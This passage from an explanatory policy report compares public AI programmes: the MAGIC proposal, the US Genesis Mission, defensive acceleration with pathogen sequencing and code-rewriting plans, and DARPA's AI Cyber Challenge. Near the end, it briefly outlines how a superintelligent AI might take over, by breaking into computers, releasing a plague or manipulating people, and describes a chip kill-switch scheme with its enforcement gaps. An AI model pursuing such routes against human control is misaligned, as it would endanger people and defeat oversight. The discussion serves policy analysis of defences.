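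The network's mission is much narrower than the partnership's, but neither has an end point. The network's defensive systems would have to be more intelligent than any rogue AI, so every AI advance outside the network would force its laboratories to build something stronger. The 2023 rules at least limit what members may do with the results. The memo Bengio later co-signed contains no such rule and lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits of joining.

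### The mandate questions

| Question | MAGIC | Middle-power partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | Provably safe AI, and discoveries made with it | Frontier models that members can always use |
| Finish | None, though work stops while a proof is missing | None, because the frontier keeps moving |
| Off limits | Scaling up before the current model has a safety proof | Nothing specific |
| Participants and results | Any country may join, but few see the research | Members, with licences that may depend on contributions |
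| Power to change it | A treaty, with no stated rules for amending it | The founders would decide |

MAGIC has the only firm limit on capability in the table, but it could still go on to superintelligence if its proofs kept succeeding. Its staff would also be under pressure to accept weaker proofs, because governments that had given up their own AI would be waiting for results. An outside body would therefore have to judge the proofs, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose one.

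The MAGIC proposal also doesn't specify who would lower the compute limit. CERN's convention can be amended only if all members agree, and this rule protects its ban on military work. The same rule would be dangerous for MAGIC, because one government could block any reduction in the limit while training became cheaper every year. A technical committee could lower the limit faster, but it would then be deciding which AI models the rest of the world may build.

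## The Genesis Mission: a United States programme of AI for science

MAGIC and the middle-power partnership are only proposals, but the United States already has a large public programme with a list of problems to solve. President Donald Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up American research with AI. By October 2026, the Department of Energy had selected 297 projects, on subjects from fusion reactors to the structure of RNA. The order sets deadlines and names fields of work for the programme, but Trump also presented the programme as part of a race.

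### What the order set up

An executive order directs how federal agencies use the powers and money they already have. Trump's order gave the main job to the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose Darío Gil, an under secretary and former senior vice-president at IBM Research, to lead the mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies.

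Their main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system for doing research with AI. The full text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), lists what the platform must provide:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- government, private and open scientific datasets, plus artificial data from simulations
- foundation models for particular sciences (a foundation model learns from a broad body of data, and researchers then adapt it to many tasks)
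- AI agents that explore designs, evaluate results and automate routine work
- robotic laboratories and production tools for experiments that AI directs

The datasets may be the hardest part for others to copy. Trump calls the federal collection the world's largest. The examples in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, the current list of challenges, include more than 30 years of records from nuclear waste plants, more than 150 petabytes of NASA data, and genetic data from the Million Veteran Program. According to the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), the platform is built on the American Science Cloud, which lets researchers at different laboratories train models, control instruments and share data securely.

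### One problem, round the loop

Officials call the platform a closed loop because the results of each experiment improve the predictions that guide the next one. Extracting rare-earth elements, the subject of a project led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, shows how this could work. Rare earths occur together in ores and are so chemically similar that they are hard to separate. A chemist needs a molecule that binds to one of them but not to its neighbours. The steps below are simplified, and the numbers are invented.

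1. The team trains a model on past measurements of how strongly known molecules bind each metal.
2. The model scores a million possible molecules, and a supercomputer simulates the best 1,000 in detail.
3. An AI agent picks 50 for the laboratory. Most look promising, but it includes a few because the model is unsure about them and a test would teach it more.
4. Robots make and test all 50. Three work well and 47 don't.
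5. The team adds all 50 results to the data and retrains the model, which then scores the million molecules again. The 47 failures are valuable because scientists seldom publish theirs.

The slowest step limits how fast the loop can go. Suppose a round takes one day of computing and nine days of laboratory work. Computers 100 times faster would save less than a day, while robots that tripled the speed of the laboratory work would cut the round from ten days to four. It therefore makes sense to include robotic laboratories as well as models. Once the team has its molecule, a company still has to build a plant and get permits, and the loop does little to speed up either.

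### Deadlines and challenges

The order has two features of a bounded mission, a list of challenges and a set of dated duties.

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 challenges of national importance |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers and networks available |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | Review which laboratories can run AI-directed experiments |
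| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Five of these six duties are to produce lists, plans, reviews or reports, so the department could meet them without any scientific progress. The challenges matter more. The department published 26 of them on 12 February in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). By July there were 33, and more than 15 agencies had helped to write them. Four concern health, five industry, seven energy and infrastructure, eight basic science and nine national security.

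Some have targets that an outsider could check:

| Challenge | Target |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Deliver reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half |
| Electricity grid | Make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10% |
| Drug discovery | Halve the time to bring a new drug to patients within ten years |
| Weapons design | Cut development from years to months |
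| Physics "from quarks to the cosmos" | Build AI that can reason about all the data of physics, with no measure of success |

Of these, only the drug target has a date. Gil has given other targets with dates in interviews. He wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). These would be good additions to the list, since an official can drop a date given only in an interview without telling anyone.

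### What existed by late 2026

The department demonstrated the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, 30 days before the deadline. Much of the demonstration concerned single sign-on, which lets researchers from any partner institution log in with their existing identity. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that this was "the problem we wanted to tackle". Single sign-on is difficult to provide when the partners include weapons laboratories and private companies. CDO Magazine reports that, after logging in, users will be able to reach frontier models, simulation agents and laboratory datasets.

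An announcement four weeks earlier may count as a demonstration of the platform on a scientific challenge, which a login system does not. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to develop a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide. NNSA (2026) described it as "the first tangible demonstration of the platform" and reported that the team had moved from design to flight testing faster and more cheaply than usual. The vehicle fits the challenge on weapons design, so the department probably met the deadline. The deadline was easy to meet because the order requires the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an "initial operating capability" and does not define one.

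Most of the research has barely begun. The department selected the first 278 projects on the day of the summit. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Gil had reported more than 5,000 proposals, so fewer than 6% were selected. Selection did not guarantee payment, because the department could still cancel an award during negotiations.

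The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 larger projects, worth $159 million in total, and six small ones that the department added in October. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads a project to build a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of its demonstration fusion device, which operators can use to test changes before trying them on the machine. Fermilab will design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. Each of these three projects has a product that an outsider could inspect at the end, so their scope is more clearly limited than that of the programme that funds them.

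"Super Intelligence" in the announcement's title is the administration's name for all AI, not superintelligence in the usual sense. The administration adopted the phrase in September 2026, when it signed the White House Accord with leading companies.

The first project teams include 157 companies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, helped Idaho National Laboratory build a prototype tool for designing reactors. The laboratory's director, John Wagner, expects such tools to cut design cycles from years to months, though he said this on the blog of the company that sells the computing.

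Some of the successes that officials cite are older than the programme. According to the list of challenges, a partnership on veterans' health has produced more than 50 scientific publications, and its findings on suicide and prostate cancer have reached clinics. That partnership began in 2016. Its results show that AI and federal data can produce useful medicine, but they don't show how much Genesis will add.

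### The race in the order

In the order, Trump describes "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and lists steps he has taken "to win that race". He calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House press release that day instead called the mission "Inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program" (White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025)), and Wright mentioned both the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

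McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that officials were comparing the mission's scale with these precedents. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE’s Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory cited global competition and compared the mission's urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy and its laboratories grew out of that project. But unlike the Manhattan Project or Apollo, Genesis has no single goal, and most of its 33 challenges describe a direction of research.

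It also differs from the AGI Manhattan Project that a congressional commission recommended in 2024. The order does not require anyone to build AGI, and the models it does require are for particular sciences. This limit is important but not firm. The order also seeks "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and the data centre challenge starts from the need to win the AI race. The physics challenge calls for "AI reasoning models at unprecedented scale". A model that could discover new physics by reasoning would probably be good at many other things, so the department could end up building very general AI without changing its list of challenges.

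The weapons work comes closest to a mandate to race. Three of the nine security challenges concern designing, producing or maintaining nuclear weapons. One of these aims to "sustain a decisive advantage in the pace of weapons innovation", which means a lead in design speed rather than the power to impose one's will on other states. The reason given is that adversaries are speeding up too and the United States "cannot risk falling behind". On that reasoning, no design speed would be enough, because an adversary could always match it. Other security challenges have more natural limits. For example, a tool that traces nuclear debris succeeds if it identifies the source quickly and correctly.

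### How anyone would measure a doubling

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) set out the programme's most famous goal, which is not in the order: to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Gil later told Axios that the aim was to double the productivity and impact of research spending. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) changed the goal to doubling "America's R&D output".

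Research productivity is output per dollar spent, so it can rise without any increase in output. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on research and makes 100 important discoveries. Its productivity would double if it halved its spending and still made 100 discoveries, but would stay the same if it doubled both. A government that is cutting research budgets could therefore announce a doubling of productivity in a decade when the number of discoveries per year had not increased.

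Deciding what to count is also difficult. Scientific papers are easy to count, but AI can write them, so their number could double without any gain in knowledge. New drugs are a better measure because each has to pass clinical trials. But a new drug can take more than a decade to reach patients, so many that AI helps discover in 2030 would arrive after the ten years are up. Officials would need intermediate measures, such as how many drug candidates pass the first trials.

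Even a real doubling might have little to do with Genesis, since scientists will also use companies' AI on their own. A fair test would compare similar research with and without the programme's help. The department received many applications, so it could have given platform access by lottery to some of the proposals that reviewers rated about equally. Independent scientists could then have judged the results after five years without knowing which teams had won access. This would measure the programme's effect on those projects, not on American science as a whole, but it would be much better evidence than a count of papers.

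Early in the programme, the department was still choosing its measures of success. According to FedScoop, they ranged from the capability of the platform and its models to how well managers carried out the portfolio of projects. These measures help managers see whether the tools work, but they do not track a doubling, which would require growth of about 7% a year for ten years from an agreed starting point.

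### New money and old money

The announced sums are large, but they measure different things and probably overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake.

| Announced sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $293 million | The department's first call for proposals |
| $215 million | A push for scientifically useful quantum computers by 2028 |
| More than $800 million | Support promised by companies and other partners |
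| $1 billion over five years | A partnership with Japan |
| More than $5 billion | "Commitments" by federal agencies |

The $5 billion figure needs the most careful reading because it includes datasets and facilities as well as research awards and future calls for proposals. *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (UIDP, 2026), a bulletin for universities and companies that work together, puts the word "commitments" in quotation marks. Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the NSF takes $100 million it would have spent on other biology and spends it on AI for biology, the Genesis total rises by $100 million, but American science gets no extra money. Datasets already in federal archives may be very useful to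 the mission, but opening them up is not new research.

Congress's contribution is harder to establish. The order makes its main duties subject to available appropriations. When Trump signed it, an anonymous White House official said some money would come from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law, according to *Trump directs science agencies to embrace AI*, a news report reposted by the blogger meetrajeshwar (2025). In June 2026, Gil said Congress still had to appropriate more for research for his work to last (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

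Funding for other science is falling. Kratsios told the committee that total federal research funding would drop in 2027. Members asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants the administration had held up, and about gaps between planned and actual spending. He replied that he wasn't aware of the details and that the NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has rejected reports that his own office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

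Gil may be right about his office, but his reply does not cover the other agencies, and Kratsios had already named two that would contribute. Moving money into AI could still be good policy if the loop makes research twice as productive. But the loop depends on experimental data. A chemistry model improves when chemists measure things, and many of the measurements that made AlphaFold possible came from decades of ordinary grants for determining protein structures one at a time.

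### Private models and classified results

Researchers in the programme can use AI models from industry partners, which are much better tools than the government could have built in a year. This also makes public science dependent on private suppliers, which can raise their prices or retire a model. Once a model is retired, other laboratories can't exactly repeat the experiments that used it.

The department's partial answer is the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which it launched on 7 August 2026. It asked researchers, academics and companies for advice on building its own open-weight models (Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). A laboratory could keep such a model for as long as it liked. The department is unlikely to match the best commercial models, because all the federal agencies together have committed $5 billion to Genesis,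 less than 1% of what forecasters expected the four largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026. But its models wouldn't have to be the best at everything to be useful for a specific task such as designing alloys.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the same platform serves university chemists and weapons designers. FedScoop reported that lawmakers asked about agents that act without limits and adversaries who might reverse-engineer the models. The order already requires the Department of Energy to vet outside users and enforce rules on classification, privacy and exports. The department has also promised, on its page for the mission, to open parts of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies". It must therefore decide who qualifies and which parts to open. A model trained on classified weapons data would probably have to stay classified, even if it was also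 excellent at predicting battery materials.

### The mandate questions

The department must deliver the platform, and agencies must use it to advance research on the challenges. No agency has to solve any of the challenges, though the department could hold the reactor and grid projects to their numerical targets.

The mission has no end point. Every year the secretary must review the list of challenges, considering progress, new national needs and the administration's priorities, so a new challenge can replace a solved one. So far the list has only grown. In February, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* included a challenge on constructing and operating buildings. The July list has one on the whole life cycle of American infrastructure, including roads, bridges, ports and railways.

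The executive order puts no capability off limits, and the Department of Energy includes weapons among the mission's challenges, whereas CERN's convention bans military work. An automated laboratory that can search for a better enzyme might also search for a more dangerous toxin, though one of the challenges covers screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, sees the order as a chance to modernise federal oversight of dual-use research as AI and automated laboratories speed up that research, but the oversight would have to come from other rules.

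Participation is wide within the United States, with 342 institutions in the first round, and Japan has joined as a partner. Unlike CERN's convention, however, the order does not require the mission to publish its results. It requires rules on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, and the annual report on what the mission has achieved goes to the president. The order gives Congress and the public no right to see that report.

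The administration can change almost everything about the mission. The secretary revises the list after consulting the president's science adviser and other agencies, and a president can amend or revoke the order alone. Nobody can sue to enforce the order's limits, because its last section rules out any legal right against the government. Gil wants Congress to pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission so that it can survive a change of president. Such a law could also require a public report and separate the weapons work from the open science, or it could instead make the order's language about winning the race permanent.

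## Defensive acceleration as a public programme

The Genesis Mission's list of challenges includes both nuclear weapons and new medicines. Supporters of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, would first sort these challenges and put public effort into technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out the idea in a November 2023 essay and revised it in January 2025. American think tanks have since turned similar ideas into proposals with budgets and named agencies. These proposals are somewhat at odds with Buterin's distrust of central power, because a government programme adds to that power.

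### Technologies that favour defence

Buterin wrote the first essay during a dispute between people who wanted all technology to advance as fast as possible and people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity. He agreed with the first group that delaying technology leads to deaths, but he thought the direction of progress mattered too. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and he doubted that the profit motive would have brought about the same recovery.

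His main claim is that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that the balance affects how people are governed. Communities in the mountains of Switzerland, where defence was easy, could stay free without a powerful protector, while on the open steppe attackers had the advantage and the strongest ruled. New technology can also shift the balance. For example, a country that can make a vaccine within a month has less reason to confine people to their homes.

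He divides defence into four kinds:

| Kind | Threat | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, infrastructure that works without distant suppliers |
| Biological | Epidemics, natural or engineered | Air filtering, rapid tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Break-ins, where everyone can agree who the attacker is | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems |
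| Information | Fraud and falsehood, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Notes on social media posts that appear only if users of opposing politics approve them |

A government can support the first three without taking sides among its citizens. The fourth is harder to support neutrally, because a ministry that funds fact-checking will eventually influence which claims get checked.

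Defensive acceleration builds on the older idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, so that the protection arrives before the danger. Buterin added that the protection should not depend on a central authority.

### Power at the centre

Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that a single authority put in charge of every dangerous technology for the sake of safety may itself be the danger. His examples come from Covid: research that several governments funded may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory vaccination led to a political backlash. He thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that any government writing safety rules would exempt its own forces.

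Buterin is also wary of MAGIC, the plan for a single international laboratory, which he thinks could turn into a minimal world government. In 2023 he ran nine social media polls on whether people would rather let one body have advanced AI ten years before anyone else or delay it by ten years for everyone. The body was a company, a government or an international organisation, depending on the poll. Delay won every poll on all three platforms he used, though his respondents were not a representative sample of the public.

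The criticism he found most persuasive came from AI safety researchers, who told him that good defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence could be six years away. He responded by proposing two ways to slow dangerous AI development. The milder is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any computers or laboratory equipment that an AI takes over, giving them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years.

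Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would put a component in every industrial AI chip that stops the chip unless it receives three signatures each week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each signature would work for all chips or none, so the bodies could not shut down civilian data centres while leaving an army's running. Consumer devices would not have the component, so Buterin does not aim to stop 100% of computing power.

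This would also create a central power, but one that could only stop everyone at once. Buterin prefers it to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would win the race and then force China to accept limits. But any signatory could halt the world's data centres by refusing to sign, and a state that made its own chips could leave the component out. Buterin would rely on random inspections to catch this, so his scheme has the same detection problem as MAGIC's ban.

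### From an essay to government projects

Defence needs public money because, as Buterin accepts, people can benefit from it without paying. If a company cleans the air in a railway station, for example, everyone who passes through benefits but hardly anyone pays. Buterin would like to distribute the money without letting officials choose which projects to fund. One method he has promoted is quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up private donations according to how many people gave. In the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets only $100. Sewage monitoring would probably do badly under this method because, as Buterin concedes, it can become a popularity contest in which visible projects do best.

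The Institute for Progress' *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of project plans from a Washington think tank, mostly takes the more conventional approach of addressing its proposals to the US government. The foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, cites Buterin and offers Operation Warp Speed as a precedent. That American programme helped produce a Covid vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. It is a good model for a bounded mission because it had a product everyone could recognise and responded to an emergency that would end.

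The Institute disagrees with Buterin about national power. It argues that the United States must shape AI because no other strong democracy could take over, and it supports export controls to preserve the American lead. Buterin objects that such controls are based on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side". The reason for buying a virus detector doesn't affect how well it works, but it does matter when officials decide whether to share the results with China.

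### Finding an epidemic before doctors do

Most disease surveillance tests for known pathogens. A PCR test uses probes that stick only to the genome of a chosen pathogen, so it will usually miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing breaks up all the genetic material in a sample, reads the fragments and compares them with databases. Analysts can then look more closely at fragments that have no match.

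Simon Grimm, a doctor who works on early detection, wrote the chapter on sequencing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025). He wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, to hire companies to sequence 10 to 20% of the samples it already collects from sewage and international travellers. The sewage would come from five to ten large cities, and the travellers' samples from at least three airports. The CDC would remove human DNA and publish the data within a day.

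Grimm also sets ARPA-H, the federal agency for ambitious health research, a target of preparing a patient's sample for sequencing in under two hours for less than $50. Hospital results currently take 12 hours to several days, mostly because of this preparation. The chapter gives no total cost for the plan, but the private contracts for the CDC's two collection programmes cost only $37 million a year.

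In August 2025 Grimm published a larger version through the Institute for Progress, at up to $100 million a year. The CDC would get $80 million of it:

| Samples | Cost | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | $44 million | Detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers have it |
| Waste water from aircraft at six airports | $10 million | Detect a new pathogen before 0.04% of travellers have it |
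| Patients' samples that tested negative for known germs | $26 million | Detect diseases that make people ill quickly |

The percentages come from simulations, but officials could check them by measuring how early the system detects a new strain of winter flu.

Publishing results quickly matters as much as having a sensitive test. If infections doubled every three days, the share of travellers infected would take about 18 days to grow from 0.015% to 1%, so the swabs would provide about 18 days' warning. If the CDC took an extra week to publish, it would lose more than a third of that warning, and infections would grow fivefold during that week.

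Grimm expects AI to do much of the analysis, because the system would produce billions of fragments a day. In his example, a program trained on months of ordinary data picks out a few hundred unusual fragments. A second model predicts the shapes of the proteins they encode, and an AI agent finds that one closely resembles the protein flu viruses use to infect cells and alerts a person. The CDC could do this with models that companies already sell, so the project doesn't need to train its own frontier model.

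### Rewriting the software everyone shares

*The Great Refactor* (2025), Herbie Bradley's plan in the same collection, concerns software written in the languages C and C++. These languages let a program read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, and attackers use such errors to take control. Memory errors account for around 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ code. Rust, a newer language, catches most of them before the program runs. Converting a moderately large program by hand takes several person-years, but AI can now do much of the translation, with people checking the result.

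Bradley wants a focused research organisation (a non-profit with one technical goal and a limited life) to convert 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030. The work would cost about $100 million. DARPA, the NSF or a joint programme would pay $50 million to $75 million, and technology companies could pay most of the rest. Bradley would also track how many organisations adopt the new versions, because a team could reach 100 million lines by converting easy programs that few people use.

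He estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. He assumes that attackers exploit one flaw in 200, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. A flaw therefore costs $27,000 on average, and the project would have to remove about 74,000 of them to save that much, or roughly three for every 4,000 lines. Mature code may not contain that many, but the project would break even if it removed only 3,700.

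### What governments have paid for

By January 2026 Bradley had grants from philanthropists to explore founding the non-profit, according to the Institute for Progress, but had not announced any government funding. The collection's biggest success with government was a plan for independent research laboratories, which inspired a billion-dollar NSF programme for science in general. In software defence, the US government has funded DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a time-limited contest.

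US public funding for detecting pathogens has fallen. From 2020 to 2025, the CDC spent about $360 million a year on sequencing pathogens' genes, according to *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026). This paid for 1,500 sampling sites that covered 45% of the population. The budget dropped to $155 million in 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. Most of the money had come from emergency funds, which expire in 2027, according to *Coalition urges Congress to boost CDC genomic surveillance funding* (College of American Pathologists, 2026).

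In its 2027 budget request, the CDC nevertheless asks for funding for a "Biothreat Radar" that includes metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry. The administration has therefore adopted Grimm's idea but is requesting less for all genomic surveillance than he wanted the CDC to spend on metagenomics alone. The European Union has committed €24 million to a rapid sequencing test for patients, and Britain's health service sequences samples from people with severe respiratory illness.

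Early results are encouraging. CASPER, an American research group, detected a single case of measles in sewage from the Chicago area, though finding an unknown virus is harder than finding a known one like measles. Adalja and colleagues found that data from airport screening do not always reach health officials in the nearest city, a problem that better sequencing would not fix.

### When attack and defence both get cheaper

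AI lowers costs for both attackers and defenders, so it isn't obvious that defenders gain. In an invented example, a criminal who breaks into a clinic or a waterworks earns $20,000 and does $100,000 of damage. A full defence costs $200,000, more than the damage, so neither organisation buys one. Criminals break into the clinic, which costs them $10,000, but not the waterworks, which would cost them $50,000.

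An advance in AI then makes both attack and defence ten times cheaper:

| | Attack costs | Defence costs | What happens | Owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, before | $10,000 | $200,000 | Criminals attack | $100,000 |
| Clinic, after | $1,000 | $20,000 | Clinic buys the defence | $20,000 |
| Waterworks, before | $50,000 | $200,000 | Nobody attacks | $0 |
| Waterworks, after | $5,000 | $20,000 | Waterworks buys the defence | $20,000 |

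The clinic is $80,000 better off and the waterworks $20,000 worse off, although the ratio of defence costs to attack costs stays at 20 to 1 for the clinic and 4 to 1 for the waterworks. Owners as a group gain only if there are fewer than four waterworks for every clinic.

More generally, let A be the cost of an attack, G the attacker's gain, D the cost of defence and L the owner's loss if attacked. Suppose an advance divides A and D by k. Owners who were already worth attacking (A < G) gain if D/k is less than L. Owners who had been too expensive to attack (A > G) lose once A/k falls below G.

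A public programme can improve the result by lowering only the cost of defence. If the government pays for one repair that all owners can use, and each owner spends only $5,000 to install it, owners as a group gain as long as there are no more than 19 waterworks for every clinic. This is the best argument for Bradley's project, because thousands of organisations use the same libraries and none of them has enough reason to pay for rewriting them.

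Criminals already attack software constantly, so AI that makes repairs cheaper is mostly welcome. Biology is different because few people today can make a dangerous virus, and that difficulty protects everyone. If AI removed it, whole populations would have to pay for defences they had not needed before, and the lack of profit would not deter a terrorist. *Preparing for Launch*, from the Institute for Progress, reaches a similar view. It argues that faster defence may be enough in software, but that biology also needs restrictions, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers.

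### Dual use and slow deployment

A sceptic might say that a technology is defensive only in its intended use. Programs trained to recognise engineered viruses could help someone design one that escapes detection. Even a system that can only block attacks can help an attacker. If only one country had the missile defences Aschenbrenner expects, it could strike others without fear of retaliation.

The Institute for Progress accepts that AI is dual use but argues that the order of development matters. If defenders can use a flaw-finding tool for a year before attackers get something similar, they can repair the worst flaws first. This is a good argument if the programme controls who gets the tool, but not if it publishes everything on the first day. Buterin admits that some technologies are hard to classify, but thinks the clear cases are enough to act on. An air filter barely helps an attacker,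 and writing software in a safer language does not help anyone break in. A public programme could fund these clear cases first and require a separate review for tools that find flaws or design viruses.

Slow deployment is a more serious problem. Bradley acknowledges that safer software protects nobody until organisations install it, and that critical infrastructure often runs on old versions. Publishing a repair can temporarily increase the risk, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. In biology, American regulators issued draft guidance on sequencing-based tests in 2016 and never finished it. In the example above, if the waterworks took a year to install its defence, criminals could do $100,000 of damage in the meantime.

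The Institute for Progress suggests preparing early by monitoring the capabilities of new models while they are still inside AI companies, and using the months before similar models spread to stockpile protective equipment and expand sewage monitoring. Buterin's approach is better for epidemics because he favours defences that work before anyone has noticed the threat. If filtered air means that each infected person infects only 1.5 others, cutting transmission by just over another third ends the outbreak. Masks and staying at home could achieve that without a new drug. But installing filters in millions of buildings takes years.

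### Whether any defence is enough against superintelligence

Critics of the 2023 essay pointed out that smog, acid rain and the damaged ozone layer had existed for years before people dealt with them. A superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might not allow a second attempt. It would also look for the weakest defence, so secure software would be little help if the AI could use a biological virus.

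Buterin responds by considering how an AI might take over. It could break into computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, and he proposes a kind of defence against each. The limit on compute would give people time to build these defences. He calls the limit a stopgap because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. In the long run, he hopes that people will connect their brains closely to AI and become part of the superintelligence, a far more speculative idea than any public health programme.

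The critics are right that d/acc is not a complete plan for superintelligence, because its defences cover known routes of attack and a far more intelligent system could think of others. Still, the defences would make the known routes harder, and they would be worth having even if superintelligence never came. For example, a virus detection programme costing $100 million a year might detect an AI-designed virus, and it would also detect the next natural one.

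### The mandate questions

Under Grimm's proposal, the CDC would have to deliver sequencing data within a day or two of collecting a sample, and detect new pathogens before a stated share of travellers are infected. These targets are easier to check than most of the Genesis Mission's challenges.

The building phase would end in two to three years, once the airport sites were running and the system met its thresholds. The system would then run indefinitely, as weather forecasting does. This open-ended operation is less worrying than an endless race, because a new virus abroad does not require the CDC to seek more general AI or control over other laboratories.

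Grimm does not list any forbidden capabilities. He requires the CDC to remove human DNA before publishing but doesn't rule out other uses of the samples. Adalja and colleagues warn that officials could use sewage to infer rates of HIV or drug use in a neighbourhood. A law could limit the programme to infectious disease and exclude the police. It could also forbid staff from making dangerous viruses to test the detectors.

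The plan comes closest to Buterin's ideals in its wide participation. The government would pay for the data and let any company, university or foreign health ministry analyse them, as it does with weather radar. An outsider could then raise the alarm even if the CDC missed the signal or preferred to keep quiet. However, Grimm would have the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit fund the detection software, and the proposal does not require that software to be open.

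The CDC and its parent department could change most of the programme's details themselves, and Congress decides each year whether to fund it. The danger with a race mandate is that managers will keep expanding it, but Congress is more likely to let this programme lapse between epidemics. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) warned that this could happen to the sewage-monitoring network.

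## The AI Cyber Challenge: a defensive programme with an end date

A defensive programme can have a planned end, unlike the virus-detection network that Simon Grimm proposes, which would run for as long as new viruses appear. From 2023 to August 2025, the military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams competed to build software that finds and repairs flaws in other software without human help. The contest ended after two years, as planned.

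### How the contest worked

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change. Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on it, although much of it has very little funding. DARPA ran a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but with simplified programs on an artificial computer system. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source programs that matter to infrastructure such as health care and energy.

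The organisers copied these programs and planted flaws in the copies. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that an AI model could not reproduce the answers from its training data. Each system had to find a flaw, prove it with an input that triggered it, and write a repair. It then had to check that the input no longer triggered the flaw and that the program still worked. Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique of feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes.

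Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study by finalists and organisers, explain that the points reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof that a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| Working repair | 3 to 6 |
| Correct verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| Report linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

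Submissions earned full points if made immediately and half if made at the last minute, so a correct proof and repair together were worth 8 points at the start and 4 at the end. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. A system that was right 90% of the time on a challenge lost almost none of its score for it, but one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

This scoring is the best part of the design. A simpler scheme that paid for each flaw found would have encouraged teams to flood developers with reports. The penalties moved Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, from ahead of the New York company Trail of Bits to 8.7 points behind it, which cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money.

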